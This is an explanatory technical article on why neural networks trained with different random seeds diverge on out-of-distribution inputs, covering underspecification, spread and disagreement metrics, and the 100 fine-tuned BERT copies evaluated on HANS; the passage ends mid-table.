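# How much independently trained neural networks differ on out-of-distribution inputs, and what the spread says about generalisation

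## What it means for trained networks to differ on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that turns an input such as an image or a sentence into an output such as a label or the next word. A training procedure sets the weights. It starts from random values and passes examples through the network in small batches. For each batch, it computes a number called the loss, which is high when the outputs are wrong, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure stops after thousands or millions of these steps, and the final weights make up the trained network. The whole process is called a training run.

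Two runs of the same training procedure on the same data rarely end at the same weights. The resulting networks usually score almost the same in ordinary tests, but they can give quite different answers on inputs unlike the training data. Researchers have measured these differences in image classifiers, language models, speech recognisers and small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one step at a time). Some propose using the size of the difference, here called the spread, to measure how consistently networks trained by the same procedure generalise to new cases.

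### What changes from one run to the next

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the usual sources of randomness in training. The initial weights are random, and the training examples arrive in a shuffled order. Many procedures also alter the examples at random, for instance by flipping or cropping images, and many use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. A number generator supplies all these random choices, and the *random seed* is the number that starts the generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of choices, so a researcher who wants a second, independent network trains again with a different seed. What the seed controls depends on the experiment. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), where networks learn by acting in simulated mazes, one seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the training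 maps and the random draws used to choose the network's actions.

A fixed seed does not guarantee a fixed result, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns. Graphics processors, the chips used for most training, add up long lists of numbers in parallel and in no set order. They also round each intermediate sum, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) separated this rounding noise from the randomness that designers add on purpose. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Pairs of networks disagreed on 14.68% of the test images when only the rounding noise varied, and on 14.89% when only the seeds did. The chips can be forced to add in a fixed order, but in the worst case they measured,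 this took more than seven times the normal computing time.

A rounding error can make trained networks differ about as much as a completely new set of initial weights does, because training amplifies small differences. Summers and Dinneen trained two copies of a 14-layer image classifier with every source of randomness fixed, but changed a single weight in the second copy by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training both copies were back at about 90%, but they were still different networks. Over many repetitions, the one-weight change produced roughly as much variation as any other source of randomness.

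Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, confirmed that changing one weight early in training is enough to make two otherwise identical runs diverge. They also found that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on, and that pre-trained networks, which have already learned from a large body of other data, are far more stable. Summers and Dinneen, however, saw nearly the full variation even when they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes. The two findings are probably compatible, because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once and then held everything fixed, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end. For training from scratch, it seems to make little difference which source of randomness an experimenter varies.

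### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers normally test a trained network on data they set aside before training. These examples come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions, and are called *in-distribution* (ID) inputs. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution, such as photographs with added noise, sequences longer than any in training, or scans from a hospital with different equipment. A network that performs well on one kind of OOD input may fail on another, so an OOD score measures performance only on a particular change of data.

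Networks that perform almost equally well on ID data can differ widely on unfamiliar data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) took an existing speech recognition model and trained it further on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, six times with different seeds. The share of words that the six networks got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of clips that volunteers recorded themselves. Choosing the network with the lowest error on LibriSpeech would have meant choosing the one with the highest error on Common Voice.

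Some of this widening comes from difficulty and would appear on any hard material, because networks that all make few errors have little room to differ. Ginjala and colleagues checked this by dividing the variation between seeds by the average error. The result was 1.1% on easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, which suggests that the change of data accounts for most of the rise. The sample was only six networks, but all six started from the same pre-trained weights, which should, if anything, have made them differ less than networks trained from scratch.

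### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) offer a general explanation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Similarly, a single linear equation in two unknowns has a whole line of solutions and provides no basis for choosing among them.

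Let F be the set of functions that a network could compute, and let F* be the subset of F with close to the lowest possible error on the training distribution P. An ID test can establish that a trained network belongs to F*, but not which member of F* it is. The members of F* may behave very differently on some other distribution P′, and which one a training run arrives at depends on arbitrary choices, such as the seed.

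The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is a textbook epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has two parameters: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they remain infectious. Early in the epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Data from those first weeks therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day, so they fit the early case numbers equally well. Yet the epidemic peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model with gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train neural networks, and found that the starting value of D determined which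 forecast they got. Some of the forecasts that matched the early data identically differed by orders of magnitude in the number of infections at the peak.

They also analysed a simple network with one hidden layer and fixed random first-layer weights, in the limit of very many neurons and data points. Two such networks with different random weights have indistinguishable in-distribution errors, but a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple the error of one and hardly affect the other. The shift has to be designed against a particular network, so the result shows that such a difference is possible, not that an ordinary change of data will produce it.

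Nobody can write down F* for a deep network, so in practice researchers sample from it by training several networks with different seeds, checking that their ID scores match, and comparing them on OOD inputs. D'Amour and colleagues regard this as a conservative test because changing the seed samples only part of F*. Wide differences between the networks therefore reveal underspecification, but agreement does not rule it out.

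### Consistency and reliability

Networks can also all fail in the same way on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. Ink was correlated with cancer in the training images, so a network had to use it to reach the best possible ID score. Fifty runs with different seeds would presumably have produced fifty networks that relied on ink. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a structural failure, distinct from underspecification, because the training data favoured one solution. That solution was wrong for a clinic where the network is applied before a doctor has marked the skin.

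It is therefore useful to distinguish two properties of a training procedure. *Generalisation consistency* is the extent to which independently trained networks generalise in the same way, whether or not that way is correct. *Generalisation reliability* is the extent to which the procedure produces networks that generalise correctly across runs. The procedure that produced the fifty ink detectors has high consistency but low reliability.

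When each input has a single correct answer, networks that are all correct must agree, but networks can also agree on wrong answers. A small spread is therefore good news only when the average OOD score is also good. A large spread is in one way easier to interpret. If two networks give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the right answer. A large spread in scores also means that some runs found something better than others did, which would never happen with the ink detectors.

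### Measuring the spread

Suppose that N independently trained networks take the same OOD test and obtain the scores x₁, x₂, …, x_N, with average x̄. The simplest measure of their spread is the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest. The standard deviation takes every score into account:

s = √[ ((x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (x_N − x̄)²) / (N − 1) ]

Some researchers divide by N instead of N − 1 when calculating the standard deviation. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which compares 3,400 recurrent networks, divides by N and calls the standard deviation of the OOD loss "behavioural degeneracy". The choice changes the result by about 1% with fifty networks and by more than 10% with five.

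Ranges need care because they tend to grow with the number of networks. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations for ten networks and about 4.5 for fifty. Published figures fit this reasonably well. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% and a range of 83% in certified robustness across ten seeds. Certified robustness is roughly the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no tiny change can alter the network's answer. For comparison, the paper cites fifty ImageNet classifiers whose ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a range of 0.5%.

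A score is an average over many questions, and two networks can reach the same average by being right about different things. Pairwise disagreement captures this. For networks A and B it is

d(A, B) = (number of inputs on which A and B answer differently) / (number of inputs)

For N networks, where N is more than two, the measure is the average over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Zhuang and colleagues call the same quantity churn. Calculating it doesn't require the correct answers, so Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) could measure it on unlabelled data in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*.

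As an example, take three networks that answer ten OOD questions, each with two possible answers. The ticks mark correct answers.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | 60% |
| B | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |

All three networks score 60%, so the range and the standard deviation are both zero. With only two possible answers, two networks disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. A and B disagree on 80% of the test (questions 1 to 4 and 7 to 10), A and C on 60% (questions 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10), and B and C on 60% (questions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7). The average across the three pairs is about 67%. There is no question on which all three networks give the same answer, so someone who looked only at the scores would be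 wrong to conclude that they generalise alike.

If a share q of the networks predict class one on a two-class question, two networks picked independently at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The first predicts class one and the second class two with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely. The probability of disagreement is zero when all the networks agree, 0.18 when nine in ten agree, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they split evenly.

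In a small set, 2q(1 − q) needs a correction because no network forms a pair with itself. If k of the N networks choose class one, then k(N − k) of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs disagree, so the share that disagrees is 2q(1 − q) × N/(N − 1), where q = k/N. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) derive the same factor in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*. In the example, every question divides the networks two against one. The uncorrected share is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, and multiplying by 3/2 gives 2/3, which matches the average already found and is the highest possible for three networks.

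How much disagreement counts as a lot depends on accuracy. Two networks that are each right 60% of the time, and whose mistakes fall independently of each other, will disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of two-class questions. Kuncheva and Whitaker describe a statistic, kappa, that makes the comparison. If D is the average disagreement and p the average accuracy, then

κ = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p))

Kappa is 1 when all the networks make the same mistakes, close to 0 when their mistakes are independent, and negative when they tend to make different ones. It is −0.39 for A, B and C, but that example is artificial, and real networks normally share many of their mistakes. The 14-layer classifiers of Summers and Dinneen, for example, had accuracies of about 90% with a standard deviation near 0.2 points, and pairs of them disagreed on about 10.7% of the test images. If their mistakes had been independent,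 they would have disagreed on at least 18%. These were ID images, so networks with nearly equal accuracy differed this much even on familiar inputs.

The accuracies of two networks can never differ by more than their rate of disagreement, because only inputs that one network gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. Low disagreement therefore guarantees similar accuracies, but the converse does not hold. With more than two classes, two networks can both be wrong but give different answers. Zhuang and colleagues count such cases as disagreement, but Kuncheva and Whitaker do not, because they record only whether each answer is right.

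### How many networks to train

A standard deviation from a handful of runs is only an estimate, and with few runs it is a poor one. Bland (2011), in *What is the standard error of the within-subject standard deviation, sw?*, gives a short derivation for a closely related case. If the scores are normal with true standard deviation σ, the sum of squared deviations from their average, divided by σ², follows a chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root of a chi-squared variable has a variance of roughly 1/2, whatever the number of degrees of freedom, provided that the number is not too small. The estimate s is this square root multiplied by σ/√(N − 1), and so its own standard deviation is about σ/√(2(N − 1)). As a proportion of σ, the error is

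1/√(2(N − 1))

The approximate error is 35% with five networks, 24% with ten and 10% with fifty. The exact values are 36%, 24% and 10%, according to the international guide to measurement uncertainty from the JCGM (2008), a committee of standards bodies. With only two networks, the error is 76%. Halving the error takes about four times as many networks.

With five networks, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With fifty, it runs from 0.84 to 1.25 times. Estimates from five runs each therefore give little support to a claim that one training procedure has double the spread of another. Ginjala and colleagues describe the entries in a table based on their six seeds as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

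The formula assumes normally distributed scores, but in some experiments OOD scores form two separate peaks, one for networks that succeed and one for networks that fail. Rare failures are a particular problem because a sample may not include any. If one run in twenty fails badly, five runs have a 77% chance of including no such failure, and fifty runs have about an 8% chance.

The runs counted in N must also be independent. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pre-trained separately. Training each copy on a task five separate times gives 125 networks, but networks that descend from the same copy resemble one another, so the analysis keeps only one per copy. The paper also uses 1,000 runs of a small image classifier, for which the formula gives an error of about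 2%.

Thousands of training runs are affordable only for small networks. Training a large language model even twice to compare the results is usually too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a model's score fluctuates over the last few saved versions of a single run. This requires no additional training runs, but those versions share the same initial weights and nearly all of their training history, so comparing them can miss differences between runs that are determined early in training.

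### Variation within a single network

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when its weights do not change, because it normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to probabilities it computes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a model's test results into two parts, one from resampling its answers and one from the choice of questions. When two models are compared, the resampling part is usually larger. Neither part measures how much a second training run would change the results.

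Rewording a question has a similar effect. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) turned off random sampling and gave eleven language models the same requests with varied politeness, spacing, punctuation and length. None of the models was stable in every respect. The paper defines generalisation as this kind of stability. That definition has the same problem as the ink detectors, because a model that gave the same false answer with the same confidence to every wording would score perfectly.

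An experiment has to vary these effects independently to separate them from the spread across training runs. *Memory or a Clock?* does this with 30 seeds for each of two network designs. It tests the trained networks repeatedly on the same maps and divides the variance of the results into four parts: lasting differences between seeds, maps that are harder for every network, maps that suit some seeds better than others, and chance differences between attempts by the same network on the same map. More attempts average out only the chance differences, so a better estimate of how the seeds differ requires training more networks.

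## One hundred copies of BERT tested on syntax

BERT is a language model that Google pre-trained on a large body of text and released in 2018. Researchers adapt it to a task by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples of that task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same task. The accuracy of the 100 networks ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on ID sentences, and from 0.0% to 66.2% on one simple kind of OOD sentence.

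Earlier experiments had found similar variation, but with artificial training sets that left out certain examples on purpose. This training set was ordinary English, not designed to be ambiguous. McCoy and colleagues also published all 100 networks, and several groups later examined them to see whether the networks that behaved differently also differed internally.

### The task and the test

The task is natural language inference. A network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The training data came from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which has three possible answers:

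- *Entailment*, when the premise implies the hypothesis: "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him".
- *Contradiction*, when the two conflict: "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me".
- *Neutral*, when neither holds: someone who lives in Carrollton may or may not have a house there.

The OOD test was HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a collection of sentence pairs that expose three shortcuts. A network using the lexical overlap shortcut answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The subsequence shortcut requires those words to appear as one unbroken string, and the constituent shortcut requires the string to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. HANS has 30 types of sentence pair, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer in half of them. There are only two answers, "entailment" and "non-entailment",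 so guessing would score 50%. McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

MNLI contains few examples in which relying on lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They found 2,380 among 391,722, and the right answer was "entailment" for 2,139 of them, so the shortcut works about 90% of the time. The 241 exceptions make up 0.06% of the training data, so a network can get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its ID score.

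### How the 100 networks scored

Each run started from the same pre-trained BERT weights, with a small classifier added on top to produce the answer, and went through the training data three times. Only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples differed between runs. Most of the weights therefore started out identical, and McCoy and colleagues expected the results to vary even more if the pre-training were also repeated.

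On held-out MNLI sentences, the networks agreed on individual answers as well as on average scores. On average, two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, 6,526 were labelled correctly by all 100 networks and 526 were labelled incorrectly by all 100. If networks with 84% accuracy had made mistakes independently, two of them would have disagreed on about 27% of the examples instead of 6.9%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore at least 0.74. Some of the shared mistakes came from doubtful labels in the dataset. Others were on examples that required counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is.

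The networks also agreed on the HANS sentences for which the shortcuts work, with every network scoring at least 93% on each of the three groups. They differed on only some types of sentences for which the shortcuts fail. The table gives ten of these types, all of which have "non-entailment" as the right answer.

| Shortcut | Premise → hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
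| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Lexical overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Lexical overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
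| Lexical overlap | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 0% | 35% | 12% | 7 |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary. | 0% | 5% | 2% | 1 |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 |
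| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 2% | 42% | 17% | 8 |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 |

The first row is the subject-object swap, which a reader can solve by knowing who did what to whom. The best and worst networks must have disagreed on at least 66% of these pairs, because the difference between two networks' accuracies cannot exceed the rate at which they disagree.

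The passive sentences in the fifth row had almost no spread, because all 100 networks failed. When a passive premise entailed the hypothesis, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", every network scored at least 99%. The networks answered "entailment" almost every time, whichever noun was the subject of the hypothesis. A researcher who looked only at the spread would rank passives among the best-learned constructions in the test.

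On all five types of lexical overlap exception combined, the networks scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28%, so even the best did barely better than guessing. The mean score was 5% on the subsequence exceptions and 13% on the constituent exceptions.

### Following the loss from one network to another

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared the weights of the 100 networks to find out whether those that failed also differed internally from the rest. They measured the loss at points on the straight line between two networks' weights. The distance between the weights is not very informative by itself, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output.

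Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two trained networks, each written as one long list of numbers. For any α between 0 and 1, the mixture

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

is also a complete set of weights. At α = 1 it is network A, at α = 0 it is network B, and at α = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. Juneja and colleagues built a mixture at every tenth of the way and measured its loss on 512 MNLI examples, without training it any further. If the loss never rises along the way, the two networks are *linearly mode connected*. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights. Linearly connected networks lie in the same valley, or *basin*, and a ridge separates networks that are not connected.

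The height of the ridge is the largest amount by which the loss L rises above a straight line drawn between the losses of the two networks:

barrier = max over α of [ L(θ_α) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

This formula can miss a ridge in the middle of the line. Suppose the loss at five equally spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The loss never rises above its value at the endpoints, so the barrier for the whole line is zero, but the barrier between the second and fourth points is 0.2. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the largest barrier on any part of the line, which they called the *convexity gap*.

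They began with the five best and the five worst networks on the lexical overlap exceptions. The best were linearly connected to one another, and so were the worst, but the loss rose along the lines between the two groups. They then calculated the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 networks and used a clustering algorithm to divide the networks into two groups. The algorithm used only the loss on MNLI sentences. The 88 networks in one group had a mean accuracy of 30.1% on the lexical overlap exceptions, and the 12 in the other had a mean of 9.6%.

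Networks that did well on the constituent exceptions tended to belong to the smaller group, so the 88 were not simply better at grammar. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words, while the larger group was sensitive to grammatical structure and so was prone to the constituent shortcut, which depends on that structure. They interpreted each basin as corresponding to a different kind of error.

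The division into two basins accounts for about 29% of the variance in accuracy on the lexical overlap exceptions. The other 71% is among networks in the same group, which no large barrier separates. The variance between the groups is 0.88 × 0.12 × (30.1 − 9.6)² ≈ 44. The standard deviation was 11.0 points within the larger group and 3.3 within the smaller, so the average variance within the groups is 0.88 × 11.0² + 0.12 × 3.3² ≈ 108.

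The two groups also differed on familiar sentences, with mean MNLI accuracies of 84.4% and 83.9%. This difference is small, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within a group. Juneja and colleagues considered whether the basins just separate slightly better networks from slightly worse ones. They rejected this for MNLI, partly because networks that avoided the constituent shortcut tended to have lower ID accuracy. However, for 100 networks fine-tuned to recognise paraphrased questions, ID performance tracked the convexity gap more closely than OOD performance did. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 networks lay outside the main basin. It had the best OOD score, but a single network is weak evidence.

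### When a barrier means a different solution

A barrier can also appear between networks that compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. But averaging the original with the swapped copy mixes the weights of two unrelated units, and the averaged network may perform badly. Juneja and colleagues checked for this by searching for the best matching of units between two networks. They found that the units already matched, presumably because all the networks had started from the same BERT.

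Transformers such as BERT have other symmetries too. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that accounting for them can reduce a barrier further or remove it. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) conjectures that two networks must rely on different mechanisms if they cannot be linearly connected even after accounting for all symmetries. The basin result fits this conjecture but does not prove it.

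Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between networks from the two groups along which the in-distribution loss stayed nearly constant, so the valleys are not completely separate. Networks along these paths did poorly on the lexical overlap exceptions.

The 100 copies of BERT shared all their pre-training but did not all end up in one basin, so a common starting point is not always enough to keep networks together. Image classifiers had suggested that networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights all end up in the same basin. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers usually see linear connectivity only when networks share the early part of their training or after their units are matched up.

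### Joining the bottom of one network to the top of another

The loss along a line depends on all the weights, so it cannot show which part of a network is responsible for the difference. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference by *stitching*. They ran a sentence through the first few layers of one network and then the remaining layers of another, and measured the accuracy of the combination on MNLI. If the combination is accurate, the upper layers can use the output of the other network's lower layers.

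The stitching experiment used the ten networks out of 100 that did best on the lexical overlap exceptions and the ten that did worst, which gave 190 pairs. Stitching two networks from the same group barely reduced accuracy at any depth. Stitching networks from different groups also barely reduced it when the join was in the first three quarters of the network, but accuracy fell sharply when the join was higher. BERT has 12 layers, so the two groups seem to process sentences in compatible ways up to about the ninth layer and to diverge after it.

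Many stitching experiments train a small extra layer to translate between the two networks, and that layer can solve part of the task itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that such a layer can make networks appear compatible even when they rely on different cues. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by joining the networks directly. However, they tested only the extremes and left out the 80 networks in the middle. The lower layers may also be compatible simply because fine-tuning changed them little, in which case the match shows only that the networks started from the same pretrained model.

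### Do distances between representations predict OOD accuracy?

Each layer of a network turns a sentence into a list of numbers called a representation. If networks that generalise differently also represent familiar sentences differently, comparing their representations could reveal differences in generalisation without OOD data. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested this idea on the same 100 networks in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021).

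They recorded the representations of MNLI sentences and compared them with three measures of distance. For the *Procrustes distance*, let A and B be two tables of representations of the same sentences, with a row for each unit and a column for each sentence. The squared distance is

min over R of ‖B − RA‖²

where R is a rotation or reflection and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. In other words, one turns A to match B as closely as possible and measures what is left over. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) instead compares the two networks by which sentences each represents as similar to one another. *Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis* (PWCCA) looks for pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the representations are most strongly correlated.

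Ding and colleagues used the network with the best accuracy on the lexical overlap exceptions as a reference. For each of the others, they calculated how far its representations of familiar sentences were from the reference's and how much its accuracy on the exceptions differed, then checked whether the two rankings agreed. Averaged over BERT's 12 layers, the rank correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Representations of familiar sentences therefore contained some information about accuracy on unfamiliar ones, but not enough to predict it closely.

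The relation was much weaker in a harder test. Ding and colleagues used ten copies of a smaller BERT, pre-trained with different seeds, and fine-tuned each copy ten times. The highest rank correlations with OOD accuracy were 0.24 on a test about antonyms and 0.12 on one about numbers. For 100 image classifiers trained from scratch and tested on corrupted images, the highest was 0.06. Ding and colleagues pointed out that OOD accuracy varied less in these experiments than on HANS, which left less variation for a distance to predict. Separate pre-training probably also changes the representations in many ways that don't affect performance on the test.

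Newer measures do somewhat better. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) combined several layers of each network into one comparison and raised the correlations on the two language tests to 0.41 and 0.20, but they note that no measure does well in every setting. The early success on the 100 networks therefore seems to depend on their shared pre-training, which removed most of the irrelevant differences.

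### Many equally attractive minima?

McCoy and colleagues attributed the spread to the shape of the loss landscape. In their view, it contains many local minima, points from which every small step increases the loss, and a learner with weak *inductive bias* is as likely to end up in one as in another. Inductive bias is a learner's built-in tendency to favour one generalisation over another when the data fit both. When it is weak, where training ends depends on accidents such as the order of the examples. To reduce the spread, they suggested using networks with stronger biases or training data that cover more grammatical constructions.

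The basin result supports part of this explanation, because it shows that separate low-loss regions exist and that different seeds can lead to different ones. But the networks split 88 to 12 between the two regions, so this training procedure was more likely to reach one than the other. Most of the spread occurs within the larger basin, so it does not require separate minima. A broad region of nearly equal ID loss, across which OOD behaviour gradually changes, would explain that part just as well. Both cases count as underspecification, which requires only that ID loss does not distinguish between the networks.

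Some of the spread in 2019 may also reflect how far each run had got after three passes through the training data. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning set-up and found that training for more than ten passes, instead of three, significantly improved HANS accuracy. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) likewise found that ID accuracy levelled off early and OOD accuracy started to rise much later. Their fine-tuned BERT eventually reached 86.7% on subject-object swaps, well above the best of the original 100 networks, but scored only 33.0% on clauses after "if", where the original networks averaged 41%.

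Bhaskar and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. They removed different sets of attention heads, the components that pass information between words, while keeping MNLI accuracy close to the original. The resulting smaller networks scored from 4.1% to 50.2% on the clauses after "if". Nine heads remained in all of them, including those that failed completely on HANS, and four of the nine linked words that occur in both sentences. Yet removing three of the nine from the full network cut its accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, so the correct answers also depended on heads that detect overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the network first learns the shortcut and then adds heads that build on it. If this holds in general, runs that generalise differently may share most of their solution and differ in what they have added to it. This agrees with the shared lower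 layers in the stitching experiments, although the detailed analysis covers few networks.

Juneja and colleagues found contrary evidence when they followed their paraphrase networks through fine-tuning. Networks near the edge of the poorly generalising group could drift into the other group, while those near the centre of the first became more firmly settled there. But those runs also lasted only three passes. Continuing all 100 MNLI runs well beyond that would show whether the 12 networks in the smaller basin catch up.

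The results also depend on the pre-trained model. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, with a slightly different objective. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, it did much better than BERT on the lexical overlap exceptions, and the networks no longer formed clear groups. This fits the idea that a stronger bias, here acquired from data, reduces the role of chance. But Kwok and colleagues found that more pre-training made fine-tuning less stable for some language models.

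The randomly initialised classifier may contribute too. Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier alone first and then the whole network, which shrank the barriers and weakened the grouping but shifted HANS accuracy only slightly. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that studies reporting strong OOD results after fine-tuning have often used a method without such a classifier, so their results are not directly comparable with those from studies that start with a random one. The range of 0.0% to 66.2% applies to BERT after three passes with a new random classifier, and a different procedure could give a very different range on the same sentences.

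## Stress tests of image and medical models, and how much of the spread is noise

HANS targets three known shortcuts in a single language task. D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same kind of spread more widely, in image classifiers, medical imaging, language models, predictions from health records and genetics. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Train several networks with the same procedure, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random seed.
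2. Check that the networks score almost equally on held-out ID data.
3. Compare them on *stress tests*, which measure something that matters where the network will be used but that the ID score does not capture.

The second step rules out the explanation that some runs simply trained badly. Such runs would do worse on everything, so a gap on the stress test would be little evidence of how the networks generalise.

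### Three kinds of stress test

A *stratified* test splits existing test data into groups and scores each group separately, because a good average can hide poor results for a minority. Ginjala and colleagues ran this test on Fair-Speech, a set of recordings labelled by the speaker's ethnicity, age and gender. Their six speech recognisers did worst on Black speakers, and the error rate for that group differed by 4.68 percentage points between the best and worst seeds. A 95% confidence interval calculated from only one of the networks would have been just 1.76 points wide.

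A *shifted* test uses data from a different distribution than the training data. The experimenter can alter the original inputs, such as by blurring photographs, or collect new ones under other conditions.

A *contrastive* test compares a network's outputs on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. For example, one could show a skin lesion classifier the same photograph with and without a doctor's ink mark. If the predicted risk of cancer changes, the network relies on the ink. Because the test works on single examples, it can isolate the effect of one feature, whereas an average over a shifted dataset would mix the effects of several.

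### Failures that every network shares

The remedy for a failed stress test depends on the cause. If the failure is structural, like that of the ink detectors, retraining with a new seed cannot help, and developers have to change the training data or the objective. When underspecification is the cause, they could use an additional requirement to select a good network without losing in-distribution accuracy.

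The spread helps to tell these cases apart. If one network out of fifty does much better on the stress test and just as well on ID data, the others did not have to fail the stress test to reach their ID accuracy. If all fifty fail, that is weaker evidence that failure was unavoidable. There may be no better solution, or the training procedure may be consistently biased towards one bad solution among many, and changing the seed cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

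### Fifty ImageNet classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times with different seeds. They tested the networks on artificially corrupted copies of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects taken from unusual angles and in unusual places.

| Test images | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
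|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
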